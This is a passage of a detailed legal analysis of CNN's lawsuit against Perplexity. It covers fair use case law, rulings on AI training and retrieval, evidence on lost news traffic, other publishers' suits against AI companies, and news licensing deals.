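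Finally, Perplexity asks Preska to limit any surviving claim to the trademarks CNN has shown Perplexity using. CNN lists more than a dozen, including "CNN Sans" for downloadable fonts and "Citizen by CNN" for an annual business forum. Perplexity is probably right that a news answer is unrelated to either. Losing them would barely weaken CNN's claim, since its examples all concern the name "CNN" itself.

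## Whether copying news into a search index is fair use

Perplexity has not asked Judge Preska to dismiss Count I, CNN's claim over the copies in Perplexity's search index. That claim will probably depend on whether the copying was fair use.

In its earlier lawsuit against Perplexity, Dow Jones called the copying into the index an infringement "without even a colorable fair use". Perplexity answered, according to Bloomberg Law, that "compiling copyrighted content to create a searchable database" has long counted as fair use, and that the law has always let search companies index the web.

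Fair use is a defence, so Perplexity has to prove it. The defence also makes Perplexity's answers relevant to Count I, which otherwise does not depend on them. A judge has to consider what Perplexity does with a stored copy to assess the copy's purpose or its effect on CNN's market. CNN's seven examples will therefore matter to Count I even if Preska dismisses Count II.

### Four earlier databases

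Federal courts in New York have ruled on four services that copied works in bulk and let people search or borrow them. The Second Circuit decided three of these cases, and those rulings bind Preska. Another judge of her court decided the fourth, *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, so it doesn't bind her.

| Case | What the defendant copied | What users saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) | News articles from the web | Headline, opening lines and the words around a search term | Not fair use |
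| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | More than 20 million library books | Up to three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page | Fair use |
| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | Broadcasts from more than 1,400 television and radio channels | Clips of up to ten minutes | Clips not fair use |
| *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) | Printed books, scanned whole | The complete book, on loan | Not fair use |

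Google won because people could use its search to find information about books but not to obtain the books themselves. They could find out which books contained a phrase and how often it appeared. Google permanently withheld one page in ten and one snippet on every remaining page. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks on searches and could assemble no more than 16% of a book. Google also didn't charge people for using the search or show them ads. Even so, Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

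TVEyes charged clients $500 a month to search for news broadcasts and watch clips of them. The Second Circuit accepted that helping clients find a broadcast quickly was at least somewhat transformative, but the clips they then watched were Fox's own content. On appeal, Fox objected only to the clips, not to the searchable database of transcripts behind them. The ruling therefore leaves room for an index that helps people find news, but it weakens the fair use defense of a company that also delivers the news itself.

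The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, lent one digital copy for each printed copy it held. The Second Circuit found that this was not transformative, because people read the digital copy for the same reason as the printed book. The Archive's experts said the lending had not hurt the publishers' sales, but the judges were not persuaded. The Archive had to disprove harm, and a free copy is an obvious substitute for a paid one.

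The facts of *Meltwater* are the closest to those of CNN's case. Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, crawled news sites and sent paying subscribers excerpts that matched their search terms. The excerpts contained between 4.5% and 61% of the Associated Press articles at issue. Meltwater called itself a search engine, but Judge Denise Cote thought it was a clipping service, as its own marketing suggested. Subscribers clicked through to the articles about 0.08% of the time, and the Associated Press sold licences to similar services. The parties settled, so the Second Circuit never reviewed the decision. Perplexity can point out that the Google ruling two years later was more favourable to search.

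### The purpose of the index

The first factor became harder for defendants in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. A court now has to look at the particular use in dispute and ask whether it shares the original's purpose, whether it is commercial, and whether the defendant had a good reason to copy. Preska could therefore reach different results for different uses of the same stored article. Perplexity has at least three:

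- finding the pages that bear on a question
- giving an LLM the text from which it writes an answer
- giving text to customers of the Search API

Copying news into an index is easiest to defend when the index is used to find pages. If Perplexity used its index only to return links with a line or two of text, it would be doing roughly what Google did with books and what CNN lets ordinary search engines do with its stories.

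The Search API is the hardest product to defend as fair use. In CNN's examples, it returned long passages of articles without an LLM rewriting them, which is close to what TVEyes and Meltwater did. Perplexity's best reply is that the customer is usually software that analyses the text, so nobody reads it as news. That may be true of some customers, but Perplexity sells the same results to all of them.

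Most of the argument will be about the written answers, which fall in between. Perplexity can argue that its software reads several sources, extracts the facts and produces a new text with links. CNN can argue that it and Perplexity do the same job, since someone who wants to know why 50,000 people have left their homes in Orange County can get the explanation from either. Each description is accurate for some questions. If a user asks Perplexity to compare how five outlets covered a speech, the answer is something none of them published, but a user who asks what happened this morning gets a news report, which CNN also provides.

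Perplexity's description of its product doesn't help its fair use argument. In the Dow Jones case, it claims the protection that courts have given to search technology, but in its motion against CNN it says it is "not a traditional search engine that simply returns links". A judge who follows *Meltwater* will consider how the company markets itself.

### News as subject matter, and the amount copied

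The second factor, the nature of the work, leans towards Perplexity because CNN's articles are published and mostly factual. OpenAI makes this argument about the news articles in its own case, citing items such as sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. CNN's examples contain more protectable expression, especially the two political analyses. Leval warned in the Google case that others may not freely copy and redistribute news reports just because they are factual. Courts seldom decide a case on this factor.

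The third factor is the amount of the work used. Google scanned whole books and still won in the Second Circuit, because full-text search requires copying the whole work. The court looked at how much of the text the public could see rather than how much Google copied. If Perplexity stored whole articles, that appears to help CNN, but it may not decide the factor.

Under that approach, the limits on Perplexity's products matter. Google built restrictions into its service that applied to every user. Perplexity's limits seem to vary by product, since its free chatbot refused to supply an article that CNN says the Agent API returned in full. Perplexity can reply that one case does not show how the service normally works, but it would need to produce its rules on quotation and evidence of how often they fail.

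How long Perplexity keeps the text may also matter. A search company can justify storing an article's words for as long as it needs them to match questions with pages. Keeping a full copy so that software can deliver long passages months later is harder to justify, and harder still for subscriber-only articles, because people cannot open those from a search result without paying.

### Rulings on training

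Two California judges ruled within days of each other in June 2025 that training LLMs on books was fair use, for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The authors had not alleged that Anthropic's model gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said such outputs would have made it a different case.

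Alsup also examined each kind of copy separately. He found it unlawful for Anthropic to build a permanent library out of pirated books, even if it later used some of them for training. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. CNN can use this reasoning because a search index is also a lasting collection of other people's work, and a company cannot defend every copy in it by pointing to one good use. But CNN puts much of its journalism online for anyone to read, so Perplexity's copies of those open pages are not like pirated books. The comparison is stronger for articles behind the paywall.

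In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it had shown almost no harm to their market. He thought better-prepared plaintiffs would often win by arguing market dilution, the theory that a model trained on books might flood the market with competing ones. The news publishers suing OpenAI now use this theory. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports their calculation that generating a million 500-word articles with AI would cost about $6,800, and quotes them citing Chhabria's suggestion that news may be particularly exposed. The theory is less useful to CNN, which mainly complains that Perplexity answers individual readers' questions, not that it floods the web with articles.

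The New York Times argues that both California rulings differ from its case because the authors who sued did not show that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). CNN could make the same argument, and it already has examples of Perplexity's outputs.

#### The Westlaw case

The first appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled for the copyright owner, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine for judicial opinions to compete with Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short statements of the points of law in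 a case. The district court found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) affirmed on 29 September in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, writing that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

Ross's users saw passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy, but never the headnotes. Ross argued in the district court that this made its copying fair, and the judge rejected the argument, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The ruling could help CNN, because Perplexity will say that it copies articles only to get at the facts, and the Ross case shows that a company can lose even when its users see nothing protected by copyright.

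The result is hard to reconcile with the Google case. Sag looked in the district court's opinion for a reason to treat Ross differently from Google, and the closest he found was that Ross retrieved opinions in much the way Westlaw does (*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, 2025). The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors, says the appeals court did fair use "a disservice" (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026).

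Preska does not have to follow the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. She could also distinguish its decision. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) notes that Ross's AI generated no text of its own and competed with Westlaw more directly than the big AI companies compete with those suing them. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched, whereas CNN does not allege that any subscriber left it for Perplexity. The appeals judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

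Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) describes an April ruling in which the same appeals court was more favourable to a searchable database. The court ruled that UpCodes, a website of building codes, was probably making fair use of technical standards even though it published them word for word. The organisation that owned the standards had failed to prove that the site took its market. Legislators had also made the standards part of the law, and people need the exact text of a law that binds them, whereas CNN's readers have no comparable need for its exact words.

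#### The US government's brief

The Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's fair use defence on 3 September 2026. The department told Judge Stein that using copyrighted texts to train generative tools should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The brief is useful political support for the AI industry, but it concerns training, so Perplexity can cite little of it to defend storing news for retrieval.

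### What has been said about retrieval

The US Copyright Office made the most direct official statement on retrieval in a preliminary version of its report on generative AI and fair use, published in May 2025. The Office treats many kinds of training as transformative to some degree, but it considers retrieval less likely to be transformative when a product summarises or abridges the works it retrieves, such as news articles, instead of linking to them. Perplexity's product fits that description fairly closely. Courts may find the report persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

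The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, makes the same distinction. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 29 October the foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither side in OpenAI's case. The foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its text if they follow its licence, so the foundation is not arguing to protect paid access.

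#### OpenAI's defence of Browse

Stein may soon give the Manhattan court's first detailed ruling on retrieval. In its summary judgment motion of 4 September, OpenAI defends training separately from Browse, ChatGPT's web search. ChatGPT turns a user's question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then requests the pages that look relevant, takes an excerpt from each and writes an answer.

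OpenAI compares this to the internal copying that courts have allowed when the copier wanted only unprotected material, such as facts held in someone else's database. It says users never see the excerpts and that ChatGPT limits how many words an answer can take from one source. It also says that in more than 96% of the alleged instances of copying, it received only search results from Bing and never requested the publisher's page.

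The publishers replied in a brief on 23 October. They argue that articles copied to support a chatbot's answers still serve their original purpose of delivering news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also say that OpenAI and Microsoft had no justification for copying, since the companies' experts admit that the models did not need news articles to learn general skills.

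That last argument would not apply well to CNN's case. Perplexity cannot answer a question about this week's news without a source on it, so it has a better reason to copy than a company that could have trained its model on something else. But the same need makes it harder for Perplexity to claim that its purpose differs from CNN's, because it wants the articles for the news they report.

If Stein accepts OpenAI's defence of Browse, the ruling will only partly help Perplexity. OpenAI relied on Bing's index for its search results, whereas Perplexity has built its own. OpenAI also says its excerpts stay inside the system, but if CNN's examples are right, Perplexity sells long passages through its Search API. A ruling against Browse would be much worse for Perplexity, because its practices are harder to defend on both points.

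Stein could also rule without addressing Browse. PPC Land reports that, for now, the publishers are seeking judgment on retrieval only against Microsoft, because an unresolved sanctions motion is delaying the same claim against OpenAI. Rijo wrote on 2 November that the publishers were still awaiting a ruling.

#### Silence as permission

OpenAI also argues that, even if its copying was not fair use, publishers who knew about its browsing program and did not block it in robots.txt gave it an implied licence. Times employees discussed the program within days of its announcement in March 2023, but the newspaper took nearly a year to block it. Microsoft similarly says that publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding", its term for retrieval, according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). The publishers answer that copyright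 law does not require owners to opt out, and that they objected in their terms of use.

Cote rejected a similar argument in *Meltwater*, reasoning that site owners could not use robots.txt to specify which uses they allowed. OpenAI says this reasoning is out of date because it now has separately named crawlers for different purposes, and publishers can choose which ones to allow.

Perplexity would struggle to argue that CNN consented by staying silent, because CNN says it blocked PerplexityBot and sent a demand letter. CNN may not have blocked Perplexity-User, but that program generally ignores robots.txt, and silence can suggest consent only if a refusal would have worked.

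### Which losses count

The fourth factor, market harm, will probably decide the matter, and existing law on it offers support to both sides. In the Google case, the Second Circuit accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. Its example was a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet and no longer needs the book. The court held that such a loss does not count, because copyright does not protect the date. The harm must come from copied expression and be "meaningful or significant".

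Perplexity's best argument on Count I is that a fall in CNN's traffic would not by itself show the kind of harm that copyright law recognises. Many people who read an answer instead of a CNN story wanted only a fact, and CNN has no right to charge for facts.

CNN has several replies. Google's snippets only occasionally gave readers all they needed, while an answer engine is meant to do so for as many readers as possible. People also read news for its explanations and writing, which an answer may reuse. Courts must also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant does, so Preska would have to consider the effect of every AI company storing CNN's stories and answering from them. Lost licence fees may count as harm in addition to lost readers, as they did in the case against TVEyes.

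Perplexity bears the burden of proof, which also favours CNN, as the same rule favoured the publishers that sued the Internet Archive. The publishers in Stein's court are relying on it too. Unlike a two-sentence answer to a question about a chemical tank, a complete copy of a subscriber-only article is an obvious replacement for the original.

Perplexity also cannot make one of OpenAI's arguments. More than 95% of the Times articles in OpenAI's case are from before November 2015, and OpenAI says that a model trained on old news cannot reduce demand for today's. CNN's examples were at most a few months old when Perplexity reproduced them, and one was only days old.

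### The evidence of lost readers

CNN says it loses visits, subscriptions and advertising because of Perplexity, but it gives no figure for these losses. It also says its digital platforms had the largest average monthly audience of US news outlets in 2025, for the tenth year running. Perplexity will probably quote that, much as OpenAI points to the Times's record subscriber numbers. Neither figure proves much, because a growing publisher might have grown faster without the AI products, but CNN will need more specific evidence of harm.

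The only figure CNN offers comes from TollBit, which reported in February 2025 that AI bots send 95.7% less referral traffic than traditional Google search. CNN does not explain whether that compares total visits or the share of users who click. A gap in total visits would partly reflect how many more people use Google. The figure is an average across AI companies for the last quarter of 2024, so it doesn't measure Perplexity specifically. TollBit also runs a platform for licensing content to AI companies, so it benefits if publishers feel unfairly treated.

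The visitor count's most serious weakness as evidence of harm is that it includes only people who came to CNN. To measure a loss, CNN has to know how many others would have come if Perplexity had not answered their questions. Some would have used Google and clicked on CNN, while others would have asked another chatbot, read the BBC or not looked for an answer.

#### Pages taken for each visitor sent

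Crawl-to-referral ratios compare how many pages a company's crawlers request with how many visitors it sends back. According to PPC Land, the publishers in the OpenAI case used figures from Cloudflare's chief executive. In 2015, Google requested two pages for each visitor it sent. By June 2025, the ratio was 18 to 1 for Google and 1,500 to 1 for OpenAI.

Cloudflare's data show that Perplexity crawled about 195 pages for every visitor it referred to a website in July 2025, up from about 55 in January. On this measure, Perplexity treated publishers much better than OpenAI, whose ratio was about 1,091 to 1, and much worse than Google. The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair because some of OpenAI's crawling was for training and would never have produced a link.

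The ratios are good evidence that publishers get less in return from search companies than they used to, which is a reasonable complaint, but they are weaker evidence of market harm. A ratio rises if a crawler checks the same pages more often, even if the publisher loses no readers. The count of visitors may also miss people who click a link in a mobile app, because apps often don't send the website information about where a visitor came from. That would make the measured ratio too high, while any undeclared crawling would make it too low.

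#### Studies of readers' behaviour

The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On Google pages with an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits. But Google tends to show summaries for particular kinds of question, often ones with short answers, so the difference in questions may explain part of the gap.

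A randomised experiment avoids that problem by choosing at random who sees the summaries. PPC Land cites one that found Google's AI summaries reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8%. That is somewhat smaller than the gap in Pew's data but still large, and it is the best evidence so far that answers on a search page keep readers there.

The experiment compared Google with summaries to Google without them, so its results may overstate how many visits CNN loses to Perplexity. Someone who gave up Perplexity today would probably switch to a search engine that also writes answers. CNN can respond that a judge should ask what happens when all such companies copy news without permission, which the experiment comes closer to measuring.

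OpenAI's expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, found in data on individual users that people who took up ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites less. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his analysis but offered no measurements of their own. Goldfarb was working for the defendant, and much ChatGPT use has nothing to do with news, which would make an effect harder to see. An answer engine that advertises itself for gathering news could have a larger effect. Microsoft recorded lower click-through rates for several of the publishers' websites in its Copilot chatbot than in ordinary Bing search, but the numbers are redacted in the public versions of the court papers.

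*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), by the economists Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, compares changes in traffic at publishers that blocked AI crawlers with changes at those that did not. Traffic to news sites in general fell moderately after August 2024, but large publishers that blocked the crawlers lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human visitors relative to those that did not. If that is right, AI services may bring a big news site more readers than blocking them would save. The finding is awkward for CNN, though publishers chose whether to block, and those that did may have differed in other ways. Nor does it justify taking the articles, since a copyright owner may turn down a deal that would benefit it.

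#### Evidence that would fit the legal test

None of these studies separates readers who wanted a fact from readers who were satisfied by a publisher's prose, as the Google case requires. Perplexity could probably do so with its logs, which should contain each question and answer and may also record which documents the LLM received and whether the user clicked on a link. An economist could compare answers that closely follow a CNN article with answers to similar questions that give only the facts. If people click through to CNN much less often after the close copies, the difference would roughly measure how many visits CNN loses because of the copied expression.

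The comparison would miss people who never thought of visiting CNN, and it would not cover licence fees, but it would be more useful than another industry average. CNN has a reason to request the logs, and Perplexity has a reason to analyse them, even if the results might be embarrassing, because it has to prove the absence of harm.

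## Other publishers' lawsuits and licences up to December 2026

When CNN sued, copyright owners were suing an AI company every three or four days. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI copyright cases, counted 65 such US suits in early December 2025, just after The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity. Its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) showed 113 on 23 May 2026, five days before CNN filed. The blog counted 139 on 31 August, the latest full count available. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports eight new suits that month, which matches the summer's pace. If September and October were similar, the total in early December is about 165.

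These totals count suits filed, including some that are no longer active. The master list in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) still counts a case after a court merges it with another, and includes several that the plaintiffs dropped and a few scraping suits that do not allege infringement. The totals are also a poor guide to how many publishers are involved. In June 2026, for example, a coalition of nearly 400 local newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Copyhype, 2026).

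heise online's *CNN sues AI search engine Perplexity for copyright infringement* describes CNN's action as "likely the first such lawsuit by a TV broadcaster". That is wrong if it means the first anywhere. Canada's public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, joined a suit against OpenAI in November 2024, and the Indian channel NDTV asked to join another two months later. By February 2026 the South Korean broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS had sued OpenAI too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

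CNN appears to be the first American television news network to sue an AI company. Disney, which owns the ABC network, sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros., which had the same parent company as CNN, sued it that September, but those suits are about film and cartoon characters, not news. The BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in June 2025 but is not known to have sued.

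### Suits over training

Most of the news publishers' suits concern the training of AI models, though many also object to how the finished products use new articles. The best known is The New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023 after nine months of talks with OpenAI. The Times wants damages and the destruction of every LLM trained on its work. Hendrix notes that a dozen similar cases joined it before Judge Stein in April 2025. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the main issues without a trial, and no ruling was known by early December.

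OpenAI made a complaint similar to Perplexity's about "litigation-driven" prompts in February 2024, when it accused the Times of paying someone to hack OpenAI's products. According to Press Gazette, OpenAI said it had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" to make ChatGPT repeat passages from articles, and that the prompts had contained parts of the text. CNN's chemical-tank example is harder to challenge in this way.

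Nine regional newspapers belonging to MediaNews Group sued OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2025 and are seeking more than $10 billion. WikiHow and the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil sued OpenAI in August 2026. *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that those two newspapers sued both companies on 4 September 2026. All these plaintiffs have an interest in Stein's decision, but some of them also complain about paywalled articles and current products, so a ruling for OpenAI on training alone would not resolve all their claims.

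A lawsuit over AI training can fail before the court considers fair use. Raw Story and AlterNet, two news sites, alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training on them. They did not sue for infringement. Judge McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024. Tobitt (2025), in *Publishers versus AI*, reports that she found no concrete injury and no plausible "substantial risk" that ChatGPT would plagiarise one of the articles. CNN is better placed because it has registered its works and can point to seven outputs from Perplexity.

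Courts abroad have also started to rule on training. In November 2025 a German court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright by training ChatGPT on song lyrics. The same month, an English judge rejected the photo agency Getty Images' remaining copyright claim against Stability AI because the company's image model did not store or reproduce any of Getty's works. Getty has since obtained permission to appeal. The judge's reasoning would not help Perplexity much even in England, since a search index that holds the text of articles does store them.

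The Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and Postmedia are also plaintiffs in the Canadian suit that CBC joined. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI scraped their websites in breach of copyright and the sites' terms of use. Canadian publishers have since also sued Anthropic.

### Retrieval, summaries and Google

Among lawsuits against other companies, the closest to CNN's is the one fourteen publishers brought against Cohere in February 2025. They listed 4,000 articles, compared with CNN's 17,000 works, and accused Cohere of copying from behind paywalls and from sites that had blocked its crawler. The case is approaching summary judgment. Unlike CNN, the publishers also object to the use of their work for training. Encyclopædia Britannica also challenged both training and retrieval when it sued OpenAI in March 2026, six months after suing Perplexity.

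Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have drawn the same commercial complaint on a much larger scale. Chegg, an education company, sued Google over them under antitrust law in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, did the same in September. Penske said that an AI Overview appeared on about a fifth of the Google results that linked to its sites, and that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third since the end of 2024.

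Both companies said they had no real choice. A publisher could not keep its articles out of the AI summaries and still appear normally in Google's search results, and few publishers can risk disappearing from Google. They argued that Google was using its dominance in search to take content it would have had to pay for in a competitive market.

Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, dismissed both suits in Washington on 30 September 2026. The publishers' theory depended on an exchange in which they supplied content and Google supplied visitors, but Mehta found that they had described only a hope of receiving visitors. He wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

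Mehta said he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose work Google reuses without paying. But he thought antitrust law could not replace legislation when an innovation causes economic harm. In March, he had rejected similar claims from another publisher. Chegg and Penske can appeal.

Mehta's ruling doesn't decide whether AI Overviews infringe copyright, because neither company asked him to. A publisher could still sue Google for infringement, but it would have to show that the summaries copy its prose and not just its facts. Google could argue that the publisher gave permission by letting it crawl its pages, and could also argue fair use.

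Copyright also offers a different remedy. It lets a publisher refuse to have its work copied, but it does not oblige Google to keep sending visitors to a publisher that refuses. A copyright victory might therefore not solve Penske's problem, which was that refusing would lose it visitors from Google. Copyright fits CNN's dispute much better, because Perplexity sends publishers so few readers that CNN loses very little by blocking it.

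### Companies that supply scraped news

Some publishers are now suing companies that collect and sell web content. Their main target is Brave Software, which makes a web browser, runs its own search engine and sells search results to AI developers. News Corp was suing Brave by early September 2026. That autumn, The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accused Brave of being a "dealer" in copyrighted news that it scrapes and sells to leading AI companies as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*.

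Brave had already sued News Corp in California in March 2025, asking the court to declare that its service did not infringe, but it withdrew the case. No ruling on the substance of the newer suits is known.

The Brave cases could matter to CNN. CNN alleges that Perplexity gets some CNN stories from other companies' crawlers and databases, so suits against suppliers may produce evidence about who sells what to whom. A supplier also has a narrower fair use defence than a chatbot company, because it delivers other people's text and cannot cite a newly written answer as its transformative purpose. Perplexity is in much the same position when it sells long passages through its Search API. A ruling that Brave's sales were not fair use would therefore weaken Perplexity's defence of its API business, even if the ruling did not address the chatbot.

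Search companies also object to being scraped. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, the first-named defendant in Reddit's case, for harvesting its search results. Google, like Reddit, alleges that SerpApi got round technical barriers.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

Amazon sued Perplexity in California in November 2025 over Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon says Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept sending it after Amazon told the company to stop. Amazon is suing under laws against unauthorised computer access and makes no copyright claim. Perplexity says the assistant acts for the customer, who is allowed to use the account.

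In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She thought Amazon would probably succeed, because the customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. The federal appeals court for California soon put her order on hold.

Publishers backed Amazon, most likely because the same dispute could arise over their paywalls. A subscriber who lets an AI assistant log in to a news site is doing what Amazon's customers do with their shopping accounts. If the subscriber's consent is enough, a newspaper cannot stop its readers' software from collecting its articles. If the website must also consent, publishers could keep AI browsers out without proving that an answer infringed copyright, and fair use would be no defence.

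CNN makes no claim of this kind, and its Comet example would only partly fit the theory. CNN says the person who received Stephen Collinson's article had no subscription, so Perplexity could not rely on a subscriber's permission. But if CNN's server had already sent the whole text to that person's browser, it is hard to argue that the assistant broke into anything.

### Who has licensed news to whom

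CNN licenses its journalism to at least one of Perplexity's competitors. On 5 December 2025, Meta announced agreements with CNN, Fox News, USA Today and several other publishers to bring current news into its Meta AI assistant. The announcement came eleven days after CNN's term sheet with Perplexity ended and five days before CNN sent Perplexity its demand letter. The Google agreement came afterwards.

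The timing suggests that CNN was willing to let an AI assistant use its news in answers, the one point on which it says the talks with Perplexity broke down. Neither CNN nor Meta has said what limits apply. Meta promised prominent links to its partners' sites, and CNN may have got the restrictions on length or storage that Perplexity refused, or simply more money.

The Meta deal helps CNN show that a market for AI licences exists. It is better evidence than the unfinished contract with Perplexity because a willing buyer and seller completed it. But it also supports Perplexity's likely argument that damages would be enough and an injunction is unnecessary.

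Press Gazette lists several dozen agreements between publishers and AI companies. The amounts mostly come from press reports, and most contracts are secret.

| AI company | Publishers include | What is known of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Time, Der Spiegel, Los Angeles Times, The Independent, Le Monde, Gannett | Programme members share advertising revenue; sums undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Associated Press, Axel Springer, Financial Times, News Corp, Condé Nast, The Guardian | News Corp: reportedly more than $250 million over five years |
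| Microsoft | Reuters, Financial Times, Axel Springer, People Inc | People Inc: payment for each use |
| Amazon | The New York Times, Condé Nast, Hearst, Reach | Times: $20 million to $25 million a year; Reach: payment by usage |
| Meta | CNN, Fox News, Reuters, USA Today, News Corp | News Corp: up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Google | Associated Press, The Guardian, The Washington Post, Financial Times, CNN | Publishers are believed to receive cash; Google does not call the deals licences |

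Several of these publishers are also suing AI companies. The Times licenses its work to Amazon and is suing OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and Brave. News Corp licenses its work to OpenAI and Meta and is suing Perplexity and Brave. Condé Nast and The Guardian have contracts with OpenAI and are suing Cohere. These publishers are willing to license their work to AI companies but object to its unlicensed use.

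The licences permit different uses. The Times's deal with Amazon lets Amazon train its models on Times articles and show summaries and short excerpts from them. Le Monde's 2025 agreement with Perplexity lets Perplexity use Le Monde articles in answers, with a link each time, but not for training. CNN challenges roughly the same use of its own articles in Count I. Perplexity's October 2025 agreement with Getty Images covers displaying photographs with credits.

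Smaller publishers have fewer offers. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* says OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a few more, and Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. ProRata, a start-up with its own answer engine, has signed more than 500 publications by promising them half its revenue, which may not be much because the company is small. Google is also testing payments to publishers whose work contributes significantly to some of its AI answers.

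### Is there a price for news?

In the largest known settlement, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Cleary Gottlieb noted in January 2026 that final approval was still pending. By August, the blog's map of cases listed the class action as settled.

At the $3,000 a work that Anthropic paid, CNN's 17,000 works would be worth $51 million, but that rate is a poor guide to the value of news. Anthropic was paying for pirated books, not for training. It faced up to $150,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and could not afford to lose. A court might also count CNN's nine registrations as nine works, which would reduce the total to $27,000 at the same rate. Books take longer to write than most articles and sell for longer. The settlement also resolved past claims without giving Anthropic any right to copy new books.

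The Yomiuri Shimbun is asking a Japanese court for ¥16,500, or about £83, for each of 119,467 articles that it says Perplexity took between February and June 2025. That adds up to nearly £10 million, and the newspaper is also claiming for lost advertising. The ¥16,500 figure is the closest thing to a price per article, but no court or buyer has accepted it.

Licence fees are better evidence of what AI companies will pay, but they are hard to convert into a rate. News Corp's contracts with OpenAI and Meta are each worth about $50 million a year, which is perhaps the nearest thing to a market price for a big publisher. But the contracts cover both archives and new articles, and a buyer may pay extra to avoid a lawsuit. The Times's deal with Amazon is one of the larger known licences, but it brings in under 1% of the publisher's revenue.

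Perplexity spent $8 million on other companies' models in 2024. A company of that size could hardly pay several news organisations what Meta pays News Corp, so Perplexity's 2025 draft agreements with CNN are likely to be a better guide to CNN's loss than other companies' contracts.

Payment by use would suit an answer engine better than an annual fee, because the company's records can show when it retrieves an article. Reach's contract with Amazon and People Inc's with Microsoft both work this way. Neither company has published its rate. A published rate would give courts a much better measure of what a retrieved article is worth.

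At the end of May 2026, Press Gazette listed no settled suit between a news publisher and an AI company. But by August, one of the three record companies that sued the music generator Suno had settled, as had two of the three that sued its rival Udio. Their settlements included licences for new services. News publishers may do the same once Stein rules, since both sides would then have a better idea of what they stand to lose.

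### CNN's place among the cases

CNN's suit is similar in many respects to the earlier ones by The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune. Bloomberg Law reports that the same law firm brought all three, which explains their shared wording.

Other publishers have also taken legal action after negotiations failed. The Times negotiated with OpenAI before suing. Mumsnet, a British parenting website, offered OpenAI a licence in 2024 and began legal action after OpenAI said it was more interested in data that was not easily accessible online. CNN and Perplexity got unusually far. They had a term sheet in force, and Perplexity had already announced CNN as a partner. That announcement led to CNN's best trademark example, which the other publishers lack.

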